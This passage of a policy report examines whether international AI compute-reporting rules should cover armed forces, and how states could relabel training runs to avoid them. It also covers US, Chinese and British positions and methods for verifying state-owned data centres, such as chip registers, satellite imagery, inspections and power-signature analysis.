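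### Why 92% can leave out the runs that matter

Option 3 looks nearly complete, but the exempt 8% is 80,000 chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the military's chips achieve 40% of that, together they perform:

$$80{,}000 \times 0.989 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 3.16 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

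and a run of $10^{26}$ operations takes:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.16 \times 10^{19}} \approx 3.16 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 37\ \text{days}$$

The armed forces could therefore complete almost ten such runs a year, or one run of nearly $10^{27}$ operations, without reporting any of them.

This is an upper limit, because the chips may be spread over many bases, with connections too slow for joint training, and some will be running finished models or simulating weapons. But the military could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in a year with about 8,000 connected chips, a tenth of its stock and 0.8% of the country's.

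The number of unreported chips is a better measure than their share. A small country with 100,000 chips that exempted half of them would have only 50% coverage, but its 50,000 unreported chips would be fewer than the large country's at 92% coverage. Scher and colleagues make the same point about old chips that nobody has tracked. The share can also stay the same while the number of exempt chips grows. If the large country doubled its stock and the military still had 8%, the run would take about 18 days.

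A rule on total training compute must also specify how to count operations. An army that trained in 8-bit numbers could halve its reported total by converting it to 16-bit equivalents. Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting operations with and without this conversion and using the higher total.

### Moving a run into the exempt pool

The percentages in the table are based on everyone staying in the same category after the rule takes effect. But under options 1 to 3, a state that wants to hide a training run can relabel it by changing the legal status of the customer, the owner or the project, without having to move any chips.

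Under option 1, a city could buy a controlling stake in a private cloud company, which would remove the company's customers from the reports, or a private laboratory could take a sensitive training run to a state-owned computing centre. Under option 2, a ministry could sign the rental contract in place of the laboratory that will do the work. Under option 3, an army unit could take formal charge of the project and the cluster for five months while the same engineers kept doing the work.

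If a state-owned centre in the invented country handed the army 20,000 chips for 145 days, the size and length of the run in the earlier examples, the declared stock would fall from 920,000 to 900,000. A foreign government might notice the drop, but it could not tell whether the chips had gone to the army, broken down or been sold.

Military-civil fusion makes relabelling easier in China. Universities and companies there already work for both civilian and military customers, and a ministry that asked a city computing centre to accept a military client would be following national policy.

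Relabelling a training run as military still has drawbacks, even in China. A laboratory that trains a model under military secrecy may be unable to publish it, sell it abroad or let foreign staff work on it. A Chinese company hoping to make money from a model would probably prefer to report the run. The incentive to relabel is strongest for runs that the state wants for itself, which are also the ones other governments would most like to know about.

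Western governments could also relabel commercial runs as military. The Pentagon already has contracts with the largest American cloud and AI companies, so one more classified contract could be enough. China's military-civil fusion makes relabeling easier and more routine, but the exemption creates the loophole, and every country that signed could use it.

Option 4 mostly removes the incentive. A run that moves from a university to the army no longer appears under its own name, but its operations still count towards the army's total.

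### Drafting that limits relabelling

A drafter who has to accept a military exemption can limit how much goes unreported, for example by capping the exempt capacity: "The armed forces may exempt no more than 8,000 H100-equivalent chips at any time." At 40% of peak speed, those chips would take a year to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations. The army in the example could own any number of chips, but it would have to report the use of the other 72,000.

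The cap should be a fixed number of chips, because a percentage would grow with the country's stock. It should also cover rented chips, or the army could own 8,000 and rent 20,000 more. If an army needs flexibility, the cap could instead be about 70 million chip-hours a year, which is what 8,000 chips provide when they run all year. The army could then finish the run in a few weeks on a larger cluster, but that would use up its exemption for the year.

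Defence ministries would resist a cap this low. A higher cap, set at the 80,000 chips the army already has, would still stop the exempt pool from growing. Any cap would also require the army to count its exempt chips, and reporting the yearly totals in option 4 would then be a small further step.

The standard could instead exempt projects rather than organisations: "The exemption applies to a training run that the defence minister certifies as military before it begins, and ends when anyone puts the model to another use." The research institute with 40 contracts, one of them for missile guidance, would then report its large training runs for the other 39. A developer that trained a model in secret and later put it on sale would have to report the run at that point.

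The weakness is that the government certifies its own runs, and a minister could honestly call almost any general-purpose model military. But each certificate leaves a dated record that names a responsible person. The country could share the number of certificates each year without describing the projects, and a jump from two to thirty would be hard to explain away.

The reporting duty can also attach to the hardware: "Whoever holds a registered chip shall report it, and shall report its transfer to any other holder." Relabelling the customer then doesn't remove the duty, because the chip stays on the register when the army takes it over. In the most detailed version, drafted by Scher and colleagues, each country would file a register of its chip clusters, with locations, quantities, serial numbers where available and the connections between chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Countries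 would give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so that nobody could declare chips broken and keep using them.

Their draft also forbids countries to split up, hide or reassign chips to escape registration, and it tracks new chips from the factory to the data centre. Tracking from the factory matters for China because Huawei designs AI chips that domestic plants can make, and a register that began with American export records would omit these chips.

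A duty to report hardware limits relabelling most, but it covers chips and not training. A drafter could combine it with project-by-project exemptions. Other governments would then know that the army had 80,000 chips and had certified six runs, but not what the runs were for. Armies would object to listing locations. The register could omit them for military sites, but it would then be harder to check.

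### Two proposals with opposite scopes

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving armed forces out of a first agreement. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of AI companies meets a common standard. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with the companies directly, much as national aviation authorities do under international rules, so companies would not have to reveal their secrets to a foreign body.

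They give three reasons to start with civilian AI. First, companies were ahead of governments. American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, against roughly $3 billion from the US government. Second, countries were already discussing domestic rules for companies, which made international ones feasible. Third, arms control is slow and often fails. They still consider regulating military AI urgent and want governments to pursue it in parallel. They expect that monitoring methods tested on companies could later help monitor armies.

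The proposal counts all AI as civilian except what is "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes". In the invented country, a state laboratory's weather model would be civilian because weather forecasting is not a sensitive purpose, so the scope is close to option 3. But Trager and colleagues also write that the distinction depends on how someone applies the technology. By that test, a commercial model that the PLA downloads and uses is military, even though it is civilian when judged by who built it. Who built the model is the better test for a reporting rule, because a provider can know who ordered a training run but not who will use the model two years later.

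A shared standard is harder to enforce against an army than against a company. The threat of losing foreign markets can put pressure on a firm that sells abroad, but not on an army, which has no exports. Controls on chip exports could affect an army, though less so in a country that makes its own chips.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, want rules that cover large-scale compute whoever owns it. They aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that could outthink humans well enough to destroy humanity. Training above $10^{24}$ operations would be illegal, and runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The army in the example could pass the lower threshold in a little over five minutes and the upper one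 in about nine hours.

The draft covers state-run training by requiring a country to report runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", where "Party" means the state itself. The American proposals used "person", which left it unclear whether federal agencies had to report anything. A drafter who wanted to include armies could use the draft's wording without adopting its ban.

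Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory asked for in 2025 would not have exceeded this limit, but nearly all useful military clusters would be far above it. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to object, and they would adjust the checks to the sensitivity of the site. A military data centre might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, but it would not be exempt. They admit that other countries might think this unfair, and that governments do not yet have the political will for the agreement.

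Much of the disagreement comes from the two proposals' different aims. Trager and colleagues want to make companies' products safer, which a rule can do even if it exempts armies. A worldwide halt would fail if even one army carried on. A shared reporting rule falls between the two, because governments could use it to supervise companies or to reassure each other about their own programmes. Exempting the military would do little harm to the supervision of companies but would make the rule nearly useless for reassuring other governments.

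### Arguments for exempting the military

The main argument for an exemption is that reports could give away military secrets. Reporting only yearly totals would reduce this risk, since they leave out dates, places and purposes, and an army could report them late or in broad bands. But broad bands also hide what other governments want to know. If an army reported only that it had between 30,000 and 100,000 chips, it could add as many as 70,000 without changing its report. Those extra chips could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations about every 42 days.

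Governments may also refuse to join a rule that covers their armed forces. The defence exemptions in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention suggest this, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable exclusions across its sample. However, China and the United States did open military sites to chemical weapons inspectors, though they gained a ban on their rivals' chemical weapons in return. A drafter could also make a military exemption expire after, say, three years unless members agreed to renew it, so that governments could join without permanently deciding whether the rule should cover their armed forces.

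Supporters of an exemption add that some reporting is better than none. Commercial laboratories build the best models in both China and the United States, so option 3 would cover most of the training that now worries regulators. Officials would also gain practice with the forms and figures. Opponents reply that a partial rule can push sensitive work into the exempt pool, in which case reports of steady civilian training may give false comfort. Limits meant to be temporary can also last. Decades after the nuclear powers first offered civilian sites to inspectors, they still choose which ones to offer.

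### Arguments for including it

One argument against the exemption is that 80,000 exempt chips are enough for the largest training runs a rule is likely to cover. A defender of the exemption could answer that no public record shows the PLA training on anything like this scale, and that Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist. They also warned that this could change as governments came to see what advanced AI might mean for their power. An exemption that is harmless when an army has 500 chips may not be when it has 80,000, which is a good reason to agree on a cap early, while it would restrict the armies little.

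Critics also argue that a dangerous model is no safer when an army trains it. Trager and colleagues accept that military competition can be fiercer than competition between firms, and that countries which have fallen behind may have the strongest reasons to cut corners on safety. The other side replies that a report does not make a model safer either, and that only the army's own tests and commanders can. This is true, but a government that knows a rival has begun a very large run can ask about it, and may be less likely to mistake a modest programme for a huge one.

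Mistrust is another reason to include armies. If each side is allowed to hide military chips, each is likely to assume that the other is hiding many. A government could say that its army has strict internal rules, but outsiders would struggle to confirm this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* left defence out of its survey partly because governments often do not publish their defence rules, so researchers cannot tell a secret rule from one that does not exist. Sceptics reply that a total reported by an army would not be much more convincing if nobody had checked it. How far other governments could check it depends on the methods available for sites that a state owns and uses itself.

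On balance, the case for including the military in some form is stronger for a rule between rivals than for a domestic one. Full reports on each military run are probably unachievable. Yearly totals, or a capped exemption with a hardware register, would protect most of what armies have good reason to hide and still prevent the exempt pool from growing unnoticed.

### What China, the United States and Britain have said

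The three governments have talked about military AI and about international rules for AI, but mostly as separate subjects.

In February 2025, China signed the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. At a UN Security Council debate that September, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China's representative, Ma Zhaoxu, called for AI to stay under human control and for countries to prevent weapons that kill without human involvement. Ma's request covered how armies use AI in combat, but not whether they report what they train.

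At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries, including Britain, endorsed a set of non-binding principles. One principle encouraged governments to share information about their national oversight of military AI where this was consistent with national security. That is much weaker than a duty to report training, but the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI computing power, still did not endorse the principles.

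Chinese officials have since repeated that they want the United Nations to be the main forum. On 15 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control and said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). His remarks, as Xinhua reported them, neither mention nor exclude armed forces, so a negotiator could ask whether "all countries working together" covers the AI that each country's armed forces train.

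China and the United States have also begun to talk directly about AI. Their first dialogue took place within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China calls them the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In the sentences announcing the dialogue, the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention military or state-run AI.

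The summit dealt with military matters separately. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A compute rule that covered armed forces would need both trade and military officials, because trade negotiators are unlikely to have the authority to promise reports from the PLA or the Pentagon.

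Guo was then asked whether the dialogue meant China had moved towards the American approach. In Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the United States. China might therefore accept a rule that it first negotiated with the United States, but it would probably want to take the result to the UN.

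Britain has made the most specific proposal of the three. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, announces that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would have four aims:

- people can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in
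- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not mention compute thresholds, armed forces or training by governments. Its aims on openness and independent checks come closest to a reporting rule, and both apply to "developers". A defence ministry that trains a model is a developer in the ordinary sense, but the announcement mostly discusses companies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before it was made.

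Britain also has its own reasons to be careful about including armies. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe military AI as a national priority and write that the new government has become more committed to its ambitions. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, so no British statute yet shows how the government would treat its own ministries.

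A cyber security bill before Parliament would bring data centres under tougher rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the government said it would amend the bill to promise a review of whether the rules should also cover government services. The review concerns cyber security, not AI training, but it is a small sign that a government is willing to reconsider its own exemption.

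Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain will need both the United States and China on board. Britain could easily lose them by demanding military reports at the start. It could instead propose a definition of "developer" that includes public bodies, as the EU AI Act's definition of a provider does, and leave armed forces to a separate clause. The compact would then cover state laboratories and city computing centres from the beginning, and the G20 governments would have to state any military exemption publicly.

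## Checking computing centres that a state owns and uses itself

When a defence ministry rents chips, the provider's invoices provide a separate record to compare with the ministry's report. A ministry that owns its chips buys them, runs them and writes the report itself, so other governments need evidence from another source.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments could not verify a rule on the computing in each other's data centres if it were introduced immediately, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would be using AI for secret work.

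*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that owners declare their clusters and what they use them for. A government could cheat by hiding a cluster, running undeclared work on a declared one, or falsely describing a declared run. It would presumably choose the method least likely to be detected, so a set of checks is only about as strong as the weakest check.

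The methods below run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | Does a centre exist? | How big is it? | Who uses it? | What does it train? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and import records | Seldom | Only the owner's total stock | No | No | In use |
| Satellite images and power data | Usually, above about 10 megawatts | Roughly | No | No | In use |
| Declared inventory | Only if declared | Yes, if honest | Only if the form asks | No | Could start now |
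| On-site inspection | Only where inspectors go | Yes | Partly | Seldom | Could start now |
| Technical records of computing | No | Partly | No | Yes, in principle | Mostly research |

### Chip sales and import records

Advanced AI chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, three firms supply their high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners.

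A national figure like this does not show how many chips an army has. The 80,000 military chips in the previous section's example would be about 7% of the Chinese total, and sales records could not show whether a ministry, a university or a cloud company held them. Sales records also usually identify only the first buyer.

Baker and colleagues propose extending the records by checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. Chips already in use would be harder to include, because their owners would have to document past transfers. A diverted chip would then show up as a shortfall between the number of chips an owner bought and the number it could account for, but a chip that never entered the records would not.

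### Satellite images and power data

A large cluster turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Analysts using Epoch AI's *Methodology* look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They count the cooling units and measure their fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips. Building permits and company statements help narrow the estimate.

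The army's 80,000 H100-class chips would be hard to miss if they were all in one place. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server, they would draw:

$$80{,}000 \times 1.4\ \text{kW} = 112{,}000\ \text{kW} = 112\ \text{MW}$$

That is over ten times the 10-megawatt threshold above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. They base this on a single test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above the threshold and missed all four below it.

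The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per chip, which would give a total of 80 megawatts. An Nvidia server with eight chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and adding Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and other equipment would give a total of 140 megawatts or more.

Estimates from images have a similar margin of error. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An analyst could therefore reasonably estimate that the army's site has anywhere from 57,000 to 112,000 chips. If the army added 20,000 chips, enough to complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 145 days, the increase could fall within the margin of error and go undetected.

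Even a perfect estimate of size would not reveal the centre's purpose, because the cooling looks the same whatever the chips are training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, describes a real site of about this size, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Analysts used details such as spinning fans and parked cars to work out when its buildings opened.

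In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) infer from Huawei's documents that much of the campus is for AI, but they think it probably serves a wide range of users. Images of the campus would look the same if the PLA used a tenth of the chips.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. A centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. An army that spread its chips over many bases might have no single site large enough to stand out. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden centre of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the size of the army's entire stock. However, they think a centre at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

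If analysts miss a centre, nothing in the images will show their mistake. The best warning would be a mismatch with another source, such as sales records showing more chips than the known sites could hold. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, so a gap in public data is weak evidence of cheating. Intelligence agencies probably find more, but they may be unwilling to show how.

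A government that used satellite images to accuse another would also need a method that both governments could repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that one leading commercial model is not public. Epoch AI has made its method public but does not explain in detail how to read the images.

Electricity records can help identify a data centre because it draws a large, steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But the records have to come from the utility, and China's main grid companies belong to the state, so the government under examination would be supplying the figures. A military base in any country may also generate some of its own power, which the utility's records would not show.

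A faster meter could detect AI training as well as measure the size of the load. Training repeats the same steps many times, and the chips' power use rises and falls with each one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings a second where power enters the site. In the model, training produces a regular pulse that is absent when the chips only answer users' requests. This result depends on how the model represents those requests, and a real site would have a more complicated mixture of work. The pulse would also not show who was doing the training or what they were training.

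### Declared inventories

If the state declares its clusters, inspectors can compare its figures with the outside estimates. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, because the latter could expose a model's weights and training code. An enemy could use a list of sites to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

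Inspectors can test a long register by checking a small random sample. If 5% of the 80,000 chips on a register were missing, a random check of 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. A missing chip, or the same serial number at two sites, would show that something was wrong. However, sampling the register would never find a chip that the army had left off it.

Inspectors could do some of this remotely. In a video walkthrough, an auditor tells a person with a camera where to go and which labels to show. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* rates this method as relatively established but fairly invasive.

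Another method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The same review calls this method novel but not invasive. The method would be of little use for a secret military cluster, which would normally not be connected to outside networks.

### On-site inspection

On-site inspectors can count racks, read serial numbers and compare the power supply with the declared number of chips. They can also examine the cabling, which helps show whether the chips could all work on one large model. Under managed access, the host could allow all of this while covering its screens and withholding its files, so a declaration of hardware is much easier to check than a declaration of use.

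*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates inspections as ready to deploy, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. The strictest form of auditing it discusses combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, and is not yet feasible.

Baker and colleagues suggest two practices from nuclear inspection that would help between visits. Inspectors could check a building for hidden rooms during construction, and could install cameras that reveal any tampering.

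Signs of cheating at an inspection would include a broken seal, a gap in the camera footage, or a locked room that the host refused to explain. Each can have an innocent cause, such as an urgent repair. Baker and colleagues recommend first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and only later imposing a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

### Records of what the chips computed

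Inspectors need records of the computing itself to learn what a centre trained. One source is the chip, which could sign a digital certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Some chips already have security features that could support this, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they would withstand a determined government. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. Flaws in a chip's design often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

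Separate devices could record what goes in and out of the chips instead. Harack and colleagues think governments might design, build and install some of these within several months of focused work. The devices could use older and simpler technology, which makes them easier for both sides to examine. Combined with a test discussed by Baker and colleagues, their scheme would work roughly like this:

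1. A device on the cluster's network makes a short digital fingerprint of the data passing through it. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but can later prove that nobody has changed it.
2. The state declares the training run.
3. The state loads the real code and data into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and secured, and that neither can read. Software there checks the material against the fingerprints.
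4. The neutral centre repeats random segments of the training to see whether they give about the same results.
5. Power sensors at the original site check that the declared work accounts for roughly all the computing done there.
6. Only the verdict leaves the neutral centre.

A 2021 paper by Jia and colleagues on "proof-of-learning" introduced the idea of checking a training run by repeating parts of it. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper on compute monitoring applied the idea to rules on large training runs. Later research has shown that someone cheating might be able to fake the results of a segment, so step 4 would need further tests.

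Newer work has made progress on individual steps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Recording at one point is simpler than attaching a device to every server, but the proposal does not solve the problem of undeclared chips.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether power use reveals what a chip is doing. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of a single Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software separated training from answering requests and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. When the researchers disguised training in four ways, an improved detector still caught at least 99% of it under three, but did less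 well against the fourth.

This is a good result, but it comes from one chip in a laboratory. A military centre would have tens of thousands of chips, and staff who could keep trying new ways to disguise the work. The detector also identifies only the type of work, so it could not show that a run had passed $10^{26}$ operations or that the army had ordered it.

A false declaration might show up as a segment of the declared work that nobody could reproduce, or as more power use than that work required. Small discrepancies would be hard to interpret, because measurements taken outside the chip are never exact. Baker and colleagues think such methods suit rules that would still work if some computing went undeclared.

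An army that reported only yearly totals, as in the fourth drafting option, might not need the neutral data centre. Sensors could check the reported total by estimating the army's total chip-hours and the share spent on training, without anyone seeing a model. No government has yet tried this at a military site.

### What makes China harder to check

Foreign sales records don't cover Chinese-made chips, though China's output is still small by world standards. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. But the Horinger campus alone, which runs on Huawei's chips, has about as much computing power as the army in the example.

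The memory shortage that limits Huawei's production is also easing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. A register that relied on foreign records would therefore miss more chips each year. To close this gap, inspectors would need production figures from Chinese chip plants and some way to check them. China might consider that a larger concession than opening a data centre.

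The Jinan supercomputing centre bought its chips openly, but other chips reach China despite American controls. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better estimates and customer checks, the US government cannot know how China is using its compute or how buyers get around the controls.

A ministry with smuggled chips would have a strong reason to leave them off a register, because their serial numbers could help American investigators find the supplier. Negotiators could agree not to use the register for export enforcement, though Congress might object and Chinese officials might not believe the promise.

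Declarations of use are harder to check when a centre can serve both civilian and military customers, even if everyone agrees on the number of chips. Suppose a city centre declares 10,000 chips and says that all of them serve civilian customers. Inspectors could confirm the number in a few days. To check who the customers are, they would need the logs showing which account ran which job, and the contract behind each account. The centre's own staff keep the logs, and a university's account would look civilian even if the job was for the navy. American data centres that serve both the Pentagon and private companies raise the same problem.

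### What makes any military host harder to check

Inspectors who count an army's chips would also learn things unrelated to the rule. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Monitors might check it by looking at chip numbers, connections, network traffic and how busy the machines were. From this they could work out how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, and which sites supported secret work. The Pentagon and the PLA would therefore have equal reason to object.

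Daley argues that better monitoring can make this worse. Software that is good at spotting a hidden run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data, so the host shares less. The other side then has more doubts and asks for more access. The proposed answer is for each check to reveal as little as possible beyond whether the state complied, and for the host to see exactly what the inspectors collected. It is still unknown whether this could work against a hostile government.

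*AI Verification* (Harack et al., 2026) is more optimistic that new tools could let governments prove compliance without exposing secrets. It advises states to keep AI centres away from other sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors don't have to walk past it. It also calls for research into data centres in containers, which would still be monitored after an army moved them to an undisclosed location.

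Finding a witness that both sides trust is also difficult. If Microsoft or Amazon confirmed how much computing the Pentagon had used, Chinese officials would point out that both companies are Pentagon contractors. American officials would also discount a statement from Alibaba or Huawei about the PLA's computing use, because Chinese law can require those companies to help the state in secret.

China and the United States also distrust each other's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that they contained any back doors. The United States would be just as reluctant to rely on records from a Huawei chip. Jointly built devices, and inspectors from countries that neither side considers hostile, would avoid the worst of this problem.

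People who work at the centre could also provide evidence. Three of the six layers of checks that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. Large projects have many potential witnesses, and OpenAI, for example, named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. But military staff, in America as well as China, have security clearances and can go to prison for revealing secrets. Whistleblowers and interviews will therefore probably produce less evidence at a military site than at a company, so checks there will rely more on intelligence work, whose evidence is the hardest to share.

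Some critics, including NIPP (2026), a Virginia think tank that works mainly on nuclear and defence policy, think the whole approach is mistaken. NIPP argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and does not suit arms control, which counts and caps weapons. It also thinks China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. These objections are stronger against a cap than against a reporting rule, which lets both sides keep developing AI. But Daley concedes that a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to give its rival even a warning.

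Governments can test verification methods before they settle these questions. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Daley suggests joint technical trials and cites the scientists who spent two decades developing methods later used in the system for detecting nuclear tests. AI would need a much faster schedule. Each country could begin by offering one civilian state computing centre, such as a weather service's, where inspectors could practise counting chips and measuring training without entering a military base.
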